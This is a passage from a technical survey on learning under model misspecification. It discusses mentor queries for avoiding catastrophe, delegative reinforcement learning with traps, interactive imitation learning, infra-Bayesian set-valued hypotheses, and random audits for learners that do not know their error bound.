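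For any fixed η above zero, the agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or accept a high risk of catastrophe in the worst case. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) proves that, if the mentor can follow any policy that satisfies local generalization, every algorithm with sublinear queries has arbitrarily poor regret in the worst case. An adversary can confine the paper's construction to a fraction η of the steps and spend the rest in one distant, harmless state where the mentor always takes the same action. If the class contains only the policy that always takes that action, that policy disagrees with the mentor on at most ηT steps. The result still applies to the steps used by the construction, because a number of queries that is sublinear in T is also sublinear in ηT. When n is at least 2, these arguments leave open what happens if the number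 of disagreements grows faster than T^(1/n) but more slowly than T.

### When the distances are wrong

The distance test makes the agent robust to errors in its policy class, but the test requires exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, and they call building one a major open problem. Errors in the distances are a second kind of misspecification, and the harm they do depends on their form.

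If every measured distance is between half and twice the true one, the bounds grow by at most constant factors, and neither exponent changes. A state that seems to be within ε is really within 2ε, so the loss from a mistake is at most 2Lε. States that seem more than ε apart may be only ε/2 apart, so covering the space can take up to 2ⁿ times as many queries, or four times as many for the car.

A fixed error ρ is worse because each undetected mistake can add L(ε + ρ) to the excess risk, and ρ doesn't shrink as T grows. With the 30 wrong proposals allowed under realizability, an error of ρ = 0.01 raises the car's limit on excess risk from 0.3 to 0.6, and ρ = 0.05 raises it to 1.8. Longer runs make this worse because the permitted number of wrong proposals grows like T^(1/(2n+2)). The limit on queries can also fail. If ρ is at least as large as ε, the same state can look unfamiliar on every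 visit, and the agent may keep asking about it. Raising the threshold by ρ prevents the repeated queries but adds another Lρ to the excess risk from each mistake.

The effects of the two kinds of misspecification multiply, because η increases the number of mistakes and ρ increases the excess risk from each one. Together they contribute up to 1.58·LρηT to the excess risk, and no choice of ε removes this term.

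The most dangerous distance error is treating a crucial difference as small. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, 3.0 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, measuring distance by size alone would violate local generalization. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that encoding or the value of L, but something has to supply the correct distance to the nearest relevant state. Otherwise a single undetected mistake can be fatal, even if the agent is limited to 30 mistakes.

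### Learning about traps from an advisor

Matching the mentor is a modest goal if the mentor is cautious but inefficient. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can eventually do almost as well as the best possible policy, even if its mentor, called the advisor, is mediocre. The advisor must never enter a trap, a state from which the agent can't recover its long-run value, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some p in every state. If an environment has no traps, even an advisor who acts at random can qualify.

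The agent has N hypotheses, each pairing a Markov decision process with a policy for the advisor, and realizability means that the true pair is one of them. The agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a threshold τ. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action in that state under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, because the true advisor might take it. Otherwise, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor.

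Each delegation provides at least on the order of τp of information about which hypothesis is true. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(τp). With a suitable τ, regret as a share of the maximum reward falls like (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The other factors in the regret bound are large. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, p = 0.1 and mild costs for ordinary errors, reducing the bound to 0.1 requires a horizon of about a trillion steps, even ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant.

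Two parts of this argument can fail when the truth is only close to a hypothesis. The proof bounds the probability of discarding the true hypothesis by τ(N − 1), but this bound doesn't cover a hypothesis that is only nearly true, because a rival that predicts slightly better can gradually push its probability below τ. Kosoy's agent also never reconsiders a hypothesis it has discarded, whereas an environment that drops off the pessimistic agent's shortlist can return later. If Kosoy's agent observes something to which all its remaining hypotheses gave probability zero, its posterior is undefined and the algorithm can behave arbitrarily.

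The safety check also depends on whether a probability is exactly zero, so a tiny error can reverse its result. Suppose a broken machine stays broken forever and the advisor never breaks it. A hypothesis might give the machine a one-in-a-million chance of recovering at each step and the advisor a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it, so that all its probabilities are within a millionth of the truth. But under this hypothesis the machine always recovers eventually, so breaking it isn't a trap over a long enough horizon, and the advisor might break it. If every surviving hypothesis is like this, breaking the machine passes the check. When the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of that interval taking any action that passes the check under every surviving hypothesis, so it may break the machine.

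Plaut and colleagues' check avoids this failure because it relies on what the mentor has done nearby. But their agent learns only to match the mentor, and it needs a reliable measure of distance.

### When the expert can repair mistakes

An imitator can tolerate a constant η if its mistakes are repairable. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, study episodes of H steps in which the learner acts, an expert labels the states it reaches, and the learner updates its policy. They assume that the expert can recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most μ. By a theorem of Ross and colleagues from 2011, the learned policy's expected extra cost per episode is then at most

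μH(η + average regret),

where η is the best policy's rate of disagreement with the expert in the states the learner visited, and the average regret is that of the online learning algorithm that updates the policy. The regret term shrinks with more rounds of training, which leaves μHη.

With H = 100, μ = 2 and η = 1%, the permanent loss is at most 2 out of 100. If mistakes are irreparable, μ can be as high as 100, and the bound can then reach 100. Recoverability makes the bound useful here, much as the distance test does for the agent that must avoid catastrophes. The learner picks its final policy at random from the policies it used during training, so the bound also limits their average expected loss. Some of them may still be much worse than average, so this method is unsuitable if a catastrophe during training is unacceptable.

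Efficient algorithms with low regret previously existed only for a few kinds of policy class. Li and Zhang's algorithm works for any finite class, provided the learner can find the policy that best fits a fixed data set and can sample from a distribution that covers all the states its policies might visit often. It trains an ensemble of policies, each on the expert's labels plus random examples from that distribution. They also propose a simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, that doesn't need the covering distribution. In simulated continuous-control tasks, both outperformed behaviour cloning, which learns only from recordings of the expert, and DAgger, a standard method that retrains a policy on the expert's labels for states the learner has reached. Bootstrap-DAgger also collected useful labels more efficiently than DAgger. These results suggest that ensembles are useful in practice, but average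 performance in a simulator is weak evidence about rare, irreparable errors.

Misspecification harms imitation from recordings more as runs get longer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures misspecification between distributions over whole runs, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is related to variation distance. If the best policy's distance from the expert is D, the learned policy's loss is of order √C·D plus a term that vanishes with more data, where C is the approximation factor for the squared distance. In principle, C can be a constant independent of the run length H, but the estimator that achieves this has to compare policies over entire runs and is impractical.

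Practical methods add up a separate loss for each step, and for these methods, including some interactive ones, C must be at least of order H in the worst case. If C = H and D = 0.01, the loss is about 0.1 for 100 steps and reaches its maximum of 1 for 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. The example that proves the lower bound uses a misspecification of only 2⁻ᴴ, so it doesn't show that the loss must be this large for every D.

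The standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action, can do far worse. If an otherwise excellent policy gives probability zero to something the expert does once in a million steps, one such step makes its loss infinite, and the learner may choose a much worse policy that gives every action some probability. Enumeration similarly deletes an almost perfect hypothesis after one contradictory label. When the expert's action probabilities are available, mixing a little of the expert's policy into each candidate during training prevents these infinite losses and reduces C to order H, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the permitted chance of failure.

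### Changing what the class has to contain

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the error that arises when the policy class lacks the expert's policy irreducible, because neither a better algorithm nor more computation can lower it. This holds for a fixed policy class, but a learner may not need to represent the expert's policy. For example, an expert who chooses arbitrarily between equally good routes can have a very complicated policy even though the value of each route is simple.

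*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called OVI. It assumes that the class contains the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the expert. For each step of the episode in turn, OVI looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every value function in the class. Because the class is assumed to include the expert's true value function, the learned policy must also do about as well in reality. The learner never observes rewards, but it must be able to query the expert in states that it reaches itself. Viano and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, a learner that relies only on recordings of the expert cannot succeed in general unless its data grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies.

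In their experiments, the expert was a neural network of width 64, and the learners used narrower networks of various widths. OVI did better than DAgger, behaviour cloning and a non-interactive value-based method, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The theoretical query bound is much less encouraging, because it grows like H⁵/ε⁴, where ε is now the permitted loss. With H = 10 steps, total rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about a billion even without its other factors.

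Approximate realizability is mild in this setting. Suppose some function in the class is within D of the expert's value function everywhere. By extending the argument of Viano and colleagues, one can bound the cost of using it in place of the true function. At each step, the comparison between the learner's actions and the expert's changes by at most 2D, so the learned policy loses at most

ε + 2DH.

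With D = 0.01 and H = 100, the extra loss is at most 2, which is small if total rewards can reach 100. However, the bound does not cover harm during training, when the learner must visit states to ask about them.

If nobody is available to answer queries, the learner can stop instead. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) give a learner recordings of an expert's states and actions in one environment, and of states alone in another. The learner follows one policy that fits the recordings and compares it with a small set of other policies that also fit. In the new environment, it stops as soon as any of them would act differently. If the policy class is deterministic and contains the expert's policy, the learner rarely stops in the old environment and has low regret before stopping in the new one. With 1,000 candidate policies, it needs about a million recordings from each environment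 to keep the stopping rate to at most 0.1 and the regret to at most a tenth of the largest possible cost, with 95% confidence.

If the expert's policy is not in the policy class, requiring an exact fit to the recordings could eliminate every good candidate, so Goel and colleagues penalize disagreements instead. Their guarantees weaken gradually as misspecification grows, but their measure of misspecification is the chance that a policy departs from the expert at any point in a run, so small errors at each step add up over a long run.

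## Hypotheses that are sets of environments

The learners described so far tolerate misspecification, but each of their hypotheses is still a complete description of the environment, and none is right. The alternative is to make hypotheses less specific by letting each one be a set of environments that share some property. Such a hypothesis is true if the real environment has that property, whatever else the environment does.

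*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting how a car will move. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a second from now, but the driver decides where it goes within those limits. A hypothesis that specifies only those limits can be exactly true even without a model of the driver.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prefer hypotheses that are sets of environments to bounds that add a loss proportional to the model's error. Such bounds typically require the model to be accurate in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give another reason, for environments that contain other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy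 belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it, so Bob's assumption may be false if Alice uses one. Bob avoids this problem if his hypothesis specifies the rules of the game but leaves Alice's moves open.

Realizability is still necessary, since at least one hypothesis has to be true. But it is much easier to satisfy when a hypothesis can leave parts of the environment unspecified.

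### The reward that a set guarantees

Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy developed this idea into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they present it as a way to solve the problem of nonrealizability in Bayesian reinforcement learning.

In its simplest form, a hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The agent values an action at its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the action with the highest value. Requiring convexity doesn't change these values, because an average of several distributions can't give a lower expected reward than the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes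 this approach as separating ordinary probabilistic uncertainty from Knightian uncertainty, which an agent should not average over.

Suppose someone tosses two coins each round. According to the hypothesis, the first lands heads with probability 0.7, and an adversary controls the second. The adversary knows which bet the agent has placed and may also make the second coin depend on the first. Each bet pays 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise.

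- A bet on heads for the first coin guarantees 0.7.
- A bet on heads for the second coin guarantees 0, because the adversary can make it land tails.
- A bet that the coins will match also guarantees 0. If the adversary had to set the second coin without regard to the first, this bet would guarantee 0.3.
- If the agent bets on the second coin but picks the side by a private toss of its own, it guarantees 0.5, provided the adversary can't see the private toss.

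The agent should therefore bet on the first coin, for a guaranteed 0.7. The second coin might depend on the weather, earlier tosses or the agent's own past bets. An ordinary hypothesis would need the right probability for each of these situations, but this hypothesis is true in all of them.

Regret needs a new benchmark, since the hypothesis doesn't determine what the best action would have earned. Let h* be a true hypothesis, and let h*(a) be its set of distributions for action a. The guaranteed reward of the action is

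f(a) = min over P in h*(a) of the expected reward under P,

and regret over T rounds is

T · max over a of f(a) − the agent's expected total reward.

A regret bound must hold for every environment that fits h*, including ones that react to the agent's past behaviour. In the coin example, the benchmark is 0.7T. If the second coin always lands heads, an agent that keeps betting on the first has no regret, although it could have earned 1 per round.

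This benchmark would have helped in the betting game where the Bayesian pessimistic agent repeatedly became confident in one of two wrong models of a fair coin. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis that the probability of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the two models' values, and may vary from toss to toss. This hypothesis is true, and it guarantees 0.42 for either bet and 0.55 for passing. An agent with low regret against every true hypothesis must therefore average nearly 0.55 in the long run, even when one of the wrong models happens to fit the tosses well.

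### Learning which set is true

Robust planning starts from a known uncertainty set. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), the agent has to learn which set is true while it acts. In one example, a city adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed but unknown average number of leisure trips, which they divide unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the division. If all the lights last equally long, total waiting time depends only on the expected totals, so the city can choose a setting for which the division doesn't matter.

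Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the data and follows the one that guarantees the highest reward. It repeats that hypothesis's best action and tracks the average outcome. If the average stays close to the hypothesis's set, the average reward is close to the guaranteed amount or higher, and that amount is no lower than the true hypothesis's guarantee. If the average moves away from the set, the agent can shorten its list. The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what happens within it, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent is also pessimistic about which hypothesis is true.

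The main theorem covers hypotheses that impose linear equations on the expected outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.8". With m parameters to learn and w equations, regret over T rounds is at most of order

(R/S)·m²·w^(5/6)·√T,

plus a term that hardly grows with T, ignoring logarithms. R depends on how the equations are scaled. S measures the angle at which the sets meet the boundary of the space of possible outcomes, and it approaches zero when a set only grazes that boundary. The number of actions doesn't appear and can be infinite. If wrong hypotheses recommend a bad action only when their predictions for it are clearly different from the true ones, regret grows only like ln T.

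Appel and Kosoy reduce m² to m and extend the theory to other classes. Their bound depends on the decision-estimation coefficient. For any guess about the environment, there may be hypotheses that the agent's actions could hardly distinguish from that guess, because the predictions differ by only about ε. The coefficient is roughly the regret per round that the agent must risk on these hypotheses, even if it chooses its actions as well as possible. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret is of order √T, and if it shrinks like √ε, regret is at most of order T^(3/4), provided the hypotheses are easy enough to estimate. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes allow regret of order T^p for some p below 1.

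For robust Markov decision processes with |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of L steps, regret over T episodes is of order L·√(|S|³|A|T), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the total reward in an episode is at most about 1, then with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this bound gives an average regret of 0.1 per episode after 40 million episodes. The proof uses hypotheses with very little detail. Each one specifies a single action in every state, gives a lower limit on a combination of that action's reward and the next state, and allows anything to happen after other actions. Every hypothesis in the full class implies one of these that guarantees at least as much, so the agent doesn't need to learn the remaining details.

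### Predicting a set of labels

*Ambiguous Online Learning* removes rewards and probabilities and asks only how many mistakes a learner must make. Each hypothesis h assigns a set of possible labels to every input x. The learner also predicts a set, α, and then sees the label y. Its prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner is overconfident if its predicted set omits the label, and underconfident if the set includes any label that the true hypothesis rules out. Predicting every label is therefore correct only when the true hypothesis rules out none of them.

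Kosoy proves that, for any class with a finite set of labels, the best learner's number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. Only the first and last cases occur in ordinary online learning under realizability.

The middle group arises because the learner cannot tell when it has been underconfident. In one example, there are 100 inputs and 100 hypotheses, and each hypothesis allows only the label 1 at its own input and both labels at every other input. An adversary presents each input 100 times, with the label 1 unless the learner predicts {1}. If the learner predicts {0, 1} all 100 times for some input, the true hypothesis may be the one that allows only 1 there, in which case all 100 predictions were mistakes. If the learner ever predicts {1}, the adversary can make that prediction a mistake by choosing the label 0. The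 adversary can do this for every input but one, so the learner makes at least 99 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

For finite classes there are at most |H| − 1 mistakes, and this example shows that the bound can be exact. With a million hypotheses of this kind and 10,000 rounds, the bound is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds, but a weighted vote makes at most about 1,065 mistakes. The three groups also appear in the spam-filter problem, where the filter learns nothing about messages it hides. Kosoy shows that any such problem translates into a problem about sets of labels that has the same best possible number of mistakes.

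The theorems all require the labels to fit the true hypothesis in every round. A single label outside that hypothesis's set eliminates it, just as one exception eliminates the best hypothesis in enumeration. Kosoy leaves open the case where some labels do not fit, and reports that the classical methods did not seem to apply in preliminary attempts.

### Widening every hypothesis

If the truth is known to be close to some hypothesis, widening provides a set that contains it. Suppose that after every history, and for every action, the true distribution is within D of the one that h* predicts, in variation distance. Replace each hypothesis h by a wider one, h′, where

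h′(a) = all distributions within D of h(a).

The true environment now satisfies the widened version of h* exactly, so any regret bound for the widened class applies without further allowance for misspecification.

The guarantee is weaker, because it is now the worst case over the widened set. With rewards between 0 and 1, widening lowers the guaranteed reward of each action by at most D. The action that is really best can also be up to D better than h* predicts. Over T rounds, therefore,

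loss compared with the best fixed action ≤ 2DT + regret against the widened class.

The first term can be an actual loss even when the original hypothesis was exactly right. Suppose the first coin lands heads 70% of the time and the agent widens this to between 65% and 75%. A safe option is worth 0.66. The bet now guarantees only 0.65, so the agent may take the safe option forever and lose 0.04 per round without any regret.

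The second term can be much larger. Kosoy's bound of order √T requires hypotheses defined by equations, and widening turns these equations into inequalities. For example, "the chance of heads is 0.7" becomes "the chance of heads is at least 0.65 and at most 0.75". Inequalities can be far harder to learn. For a family of sets that approach half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds is at least of order N^((d−3)/(d−1)) in d dimensions. With d = 21, a million rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, regret is at least about 46,000, compared with √N = 1,000.

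This difficulty can't always be avoided, even in linear models. The 2DT term contains no factor of √d, but Lattimore and colleagues proved that a loss of order D√d·T is unavoidable when there are about as many actions as rounds. For large d, the regret against the widened class must account for the rest of that loss, so widening only moves the loss from one term to the other.

Appel and Kosoy use a similar construction, which they call "fattened models", for a different purpose. To handle an infinite class, they replace it with a finite grid and widen each grid point until the sets cover everything in between. They can use a finer grid for longer runs, so the width shrinks towards zero. Misspecification has a fixed width, and the same proof then gives a permanent loss. The following bound adapts their argument and is not one of their theorems. Suppose the class is finite and the truth is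 always within η of h* in Hellinger distance, the measure they use. If the agent estimates with the widened hypotheses but chooses its actions using the original ones, then over a long run it falls short of the original h*'s guarantee by at most about

2 × (the decision-estimation coefficient at ε = √2·η)

per round. Whether the guarantee degrades gracefully therefore depends on the class. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, the loss is proportional to the gap. If it shrinks only like √ε, reducing the gap to a hundredth reduces the loss only to a tenth. For Kosoy's linear hypotheses, the coefficient is at most of order ε times the square root of the number of parameters, up to logarithms and the factors R, S and w. This is the familiar factor of √d again.

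An agent with only a few actions again doesn't need hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak point out that Exp3, a standard algorithm for rewards chosen by an adversary, achieves regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, with K actions.

### Worst cases, computation and traps

A common objection is that, as in robust planning, a set large enough to contain the true environment may guarantee almost nothing and so give the agent little basis for choosing between actions.

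Appel and Kosoy reply that the agent must have low regret against every true hypothesis at once, so it must nearly match the highest guarantee among them. A hypothesis that guarantees nothing does no harm in the class, because the agent must still do nearly as well as any more specific true hypothesis guarantees. In the widening example, a designer can keep the original hypothesis alongside the widened one, and the agent will then earn nearly 0.7 per round in the long run if the original is exactly right. For finite classes, doubling the number of hypotheses adds only ln 2 to the bound on the estimation error, though it may also raise the decision-estimation coefficient.

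This answers the objection only if someone has thought of a specific hypothesis that is true. Otherwise the guarantee may stay close to zero. But a stronger benchmark isn't always available. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which competing with the best policy in hindsight leads to regret that grows exponentially with episode length.

Computation is a more serious obstacle. Neither *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* nor *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* provides an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the actions and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The agent scores an action by its lowest reward over all outcomes, with a penalty added for outcomes unlike those it has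 already seen. It repeats the highest-scoring action until the average outcome is too unfamiliar, then updates its estimate, which it does only about log T times. The first version had regret of order T^(2/3), and Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement to √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient algorithm. Examples include replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, and letting the actions form a general polytope, a region with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

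Infra-Bayesianism doesn't protect against traps. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with two environments. In both, the first move sends the agent either to Heaven, where every later turn is as good as possible, or to Hell, where every later turn is as bad as possible. The move that leads to Heaven in one environment leads to Hell in the other. Whatever the agent does, it has at least a 50% chance of going to Hell in one of the two, so it can't have low regret in both. According to the post, classical learning theory has no good answer to traps either, and infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve this separate problem.

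In the bandit version, the guarantee is empty if the environment contains a trap, such as an action that can reduce all later rewards to zero. A hypothesis must hold after every history, including those in which the agent is already in the trap. Every true hypothesis therefore has to allow for rewards of zero, so it guarantees nothing, and an agent in the trap has no regret. The optimistic algorithms may also enter a trap, because they try whichever action might guarantee the most reward. Kosoy's delegative agent avoids traps with an advisor's help, but its hypotheses are ordinary environments rather than sets.

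None of these results bounds the number of queries to a mentor. The agents in the bandit papers observe an outcome after every action and have no mentor, and the learner in *Ambiguous Online Learning* sees every label. Adding a KWIK-style "don't know" answer to that last setting would not in general bound the number of such answers, even with two hypotheses. Suppose that at some input one hypothesis allows only the label 1 and the other allows both 0 and 1, and the adversary keeps presenting that input with the label 1. The prediction {1} could be overconfident and {0, 1} could be underconfident, so a learner that must never be wrong has to answer "don't know". Because the label 1 fits both hypotheses, the learner would have to give this answer in every round, whereas ordinary enumeration needs it at most once for two hypotheses.

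## When the distance to the hypothesis class is unknown

Many methods for tolerating a gap need its size as an input. A designer who widens a hypothesis has to choose the width. The repaired enumeration algorithm for finite classes uses D to decide both when to ask and which hypotheses to delete. According to Gangrade and colleagues, the agnostic KWIK learner of Szita and Szepesvári also needs a bound on the gap, and its predictions can be off by slightly more than twice that bound. But the gap depends on the true function, which the designer doesn't know.

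### Guessing too low or too high

Suppose the repaired algorithm uses a guess G in place of D. In the earlier example, the truth is 0 everywhere and D = 0.01. One hypothesis always predicts 0.01, and the other predicts 0 at x₁ and 1 everywhere else.

With G = 0.004, the two predictions for x₁ differ by more than 2G, so the learner answers ⊥ ("don't know"). It then deletes the better hypothesis because that hypothesis's error of 0.01 exceeds G. Every later prediction is off by 1, as with ordinary enumeration.

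If the guess G is at least the true distance D, the earlier proof still limits the error to G + D, but a smaller guess might avoid much of that error. Suppose the hypotheses are the constants 0.2 and 0.6, the truth is 0.2, and G = 0.2. The predictions differ by exactly 2G, so the learner always predicts 0.4 and never asks. With G = 0.1, it would ask once, delete the wrong constant and make no errors.

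When confident errors are harmful, guessing high is therefore safer. But a very high guess is useless. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, for example, a learner with G = 0.5 never asks anything.

### Why doubling the guess is not enough

One remedy is to start with a small guess and double it whenever the labels have eliminated every hypothesis. This requires few don't-know answers. With 100 hypotheses, a first guess of 0.001 and D = 0.1, the eighth guess is 0.128, which is large enough. The learner gives at most 99 don't-know answers per guess, so at most 792 in total.

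The learner may never detect that its guess is too small. With G = 0.006 in the first example, it predicts 0.005 at x₁ and answers ⊥ at the next input, where the label 0 eliminates both hypotheses and shows that the guess was too small. With G = 0.004, only one hypothesis survives, and it is a bad one. The learner answers ⊥ only when surviving hypotheses disagree, so it never does so again and never sees the label that would make it double its guess. The same problem can occur with several surviving hypotheses if they agree with each other and are all wrong.

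A more careful learner can avoid this failure without knowing D. The following rule adapts the enumeration argument of Li and colleagues for a finite class with noise-free labels between 0 and 1.

1. For each hypothesis, the learner records e, the largest error it has observed so far.
2. Given an input, it draws an interval around each hypothesis's prediction, extending e + ε to either side.
3. If all the intervals share a point, it predicts the middle of the shared part. Otherwise it answers ⊥, observes the label and updates the records.

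The record of h* never exceeds D, so a prediction is within D + ε of h*(x) and within 2D + ε of the truth. When the intervals share no point, two of them don't overlap, and the label lies outside one of those two. That hypothesis's record rises by more than ε. This can happen fewer than 1/ε times per hypothesis, so the learner gives fewer than |H|/ε don't-know answers. With 100 hypotheses and ε = 0.05, that is fewer than 2,000, compared with 99 when D is known. Using intervals of 2e + ε on either side lowers the limit to 400 but raises the error bound to 3D + ε.

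A KWIK learner can have an error proportional to D without knowing D, but it can't find out whether D is small. Suppose all inputs are different, and the truth matches some hypothesis h wherever the learner asks but is off by 0.5 everywhere else. A deterministic learner then sees the same labels, asks the same questions and makes the same predictions as it would if h were exactly right, but nearly all its predictions are off by about 0.5. The guarantee of 2D + ε still holds because D is large, but that also makes it too loose to be useful.

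### What random audits buy

To detect such errors, the learner has to ask for the label occasionally even when it is confident. Suppose it audits each confident prediction with probability p, by answering ⊥ and observing the label. The learner makes this random choice after the adversary has fixed the input and the label, so the adversary can't time errors to avoid the audits.

Each wrong prediction then has probability p of being caught. On average, (1 − p)/p wrong predictions go undetected before an audit catches one, and the audits use at most about pT queries over T rounds. With T = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, about 1,000 wrong predictions go undetected on average, with a 5% chance of 3,000 or more, and there are at most about 1,000 audits. Raising p to 0.01 reduces the average number of undetected wrong predictions to 99 but requires up to about 10,000 audits.

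Audits also make the doubling method work. When the learner predicts, every surviving hypothesis is within G of its prediction. An audited error of more than 2G therefore contradicts all of them, and the learner doubles its guess. In the example with D = 0.1, seven guesses are too small, so at p = 0.001 the learner makes, on average, at most about 7,000 predictions that are off by more than 2G. After that, no error exceeds 0.228. If a guess below D never leads to errors above 2G on the inputs that arrive, the learner can keep it and be more accurate than the worst-case D implies.

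The algorithm of Gangrade and colleagues, which abstains at random with probability p, makes the same trade-off. With N hypotheses and T rounds, setting p = √(N/T) limits both mistakes and extra abstentions to order √(NT), up to logarithms. This bound assumes that the benchmark makes no mistakes. If it can make mistakes, a single error is only weak evidence against a hypothesis, and they report that the best balanced rate in a related problem is T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the size of the class, this rate gives 10,000 queries and 10,000 extra mistakes, instead of 1,000 of each.

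The best audit rate p depends on how bad an error is compared with an audit. If an error is as bad as 100 audits, p = 0.01 minimizes 100/p + pT over T = 1,000,000 rounds. If an error is as bad as a million audits, the best rate is p = 1, which means asking every time. Audits are therefore useful when someone can repair the errors, but they offer almost no protection when one error is fatal, since at p = 0.001 the first wrong prediction has a 99.9% chance of going unaudited.

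For repairable errors, a designer can also set an acceptable error rate instead of a penalty for errors. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) gives a method that keeps the misclassification rate below a set target throughout the run while limiting abstentions, provided the input distribution satisfies a regularity condition.

### When feedback comes with every action

The undetectable errors disappear if the learner sees a label whenever it predicts. Montasser and Yu and Blanchard extend their results on abstention to censored feedback, which hides the label only when the learner abstains. Chase and Mehalel study a spam filter that can also get the label for any message by delivering it. Its mistake bound is of order √(T(k + ln n)), where n is the number of hypotheses and k is the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes. The filter doesn't need to know k to achieve this bound.

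Bandit agents see a reward after every action, but they still can't learn D from these rewards alone. An agent that overestimates an action's reward finds out when it takes the action, but one that underestimates it may never take the action and so never find out. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, note that estimating D appears to require knowing the true expected rewards, which makes simple doubling difficult here too.

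An agent that doesn't know D can compare rewards instead of estimating it. In *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020) run several copies of an algorithm like the modified LinUCB, each with a guess for D twice the previous one. A master algorithm decides which copy acts in each round, favouring those that earn more. If the sets of available actions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, regret is of order d√T + D√d·T up to logarithms, the same as when D is known.

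The same method can choose between trusting the features and ignoring them. For a fixed set of k actions with √k > d, Pacchiano and colleagues bound regret by the smaller of (k/d)√T and d√T + D√d·T. With 1,000 actions, 10 features and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 42,000 when D = 0.01 and at most 100,000 for any D.

Foster and colleagues allow action sets that aren't random, as long as an adversary chooses them in advance. They also replace D with the root mean square, over all rounds, of the largest error among the actions available in each round. If the rewards are off by 1 in a single round out of 10,000 and exactly linear in the rest, D is 1 but this average is 0.01. With 100 features, the misspecification term falls from 100,000 to 1,000. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) adapts to an unknown D when an adversary also changes the losses over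 time, but its guarantee has extra logarithmic factors.

Choosing between copies adds regret, because the master must sometimes let the worse ones act. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that even if one copy has regret of order log T, the master in general can't do better than order √T. This added regret is small next to a misspecification term proportional to T, but trying out copies is unacceptable if one with a bad guess can do irreparable harm while it acts.

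*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) uses a single algorithm that returns to a good safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret. This evidence also depends on observing rewards, so an agent that never observes how risky its actions were, like the one that asks a mentor about unfamiliar states, doesn't have it.

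### Testing whether any hypothesis fits

An agent could also test its whole hypothesis class while it runs, and stop or call for help if no member fits the data. Shekhar (2025), in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, studies tests for independent draws from one unknown distribution. If that distribution is in the class, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm must be at most α. Otherwise, the test must eventually raise one.

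When there are finitely many possible observations, the test can compare the probability that a universal predictor gives the data so far with the highest probability that any member of the class gives them. The universal predictor starts with no fixed model and learns the frequencies as it goes. The test raises an alarm when the predictor's probability is more than 1/α times the highest probability from the class. If the true distribution is in the class, the ratio of these two probabilities can't exceed the predictor's probability divided by the true one. That second ratio is a martingale starting at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

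Any such test needs, on average, at least

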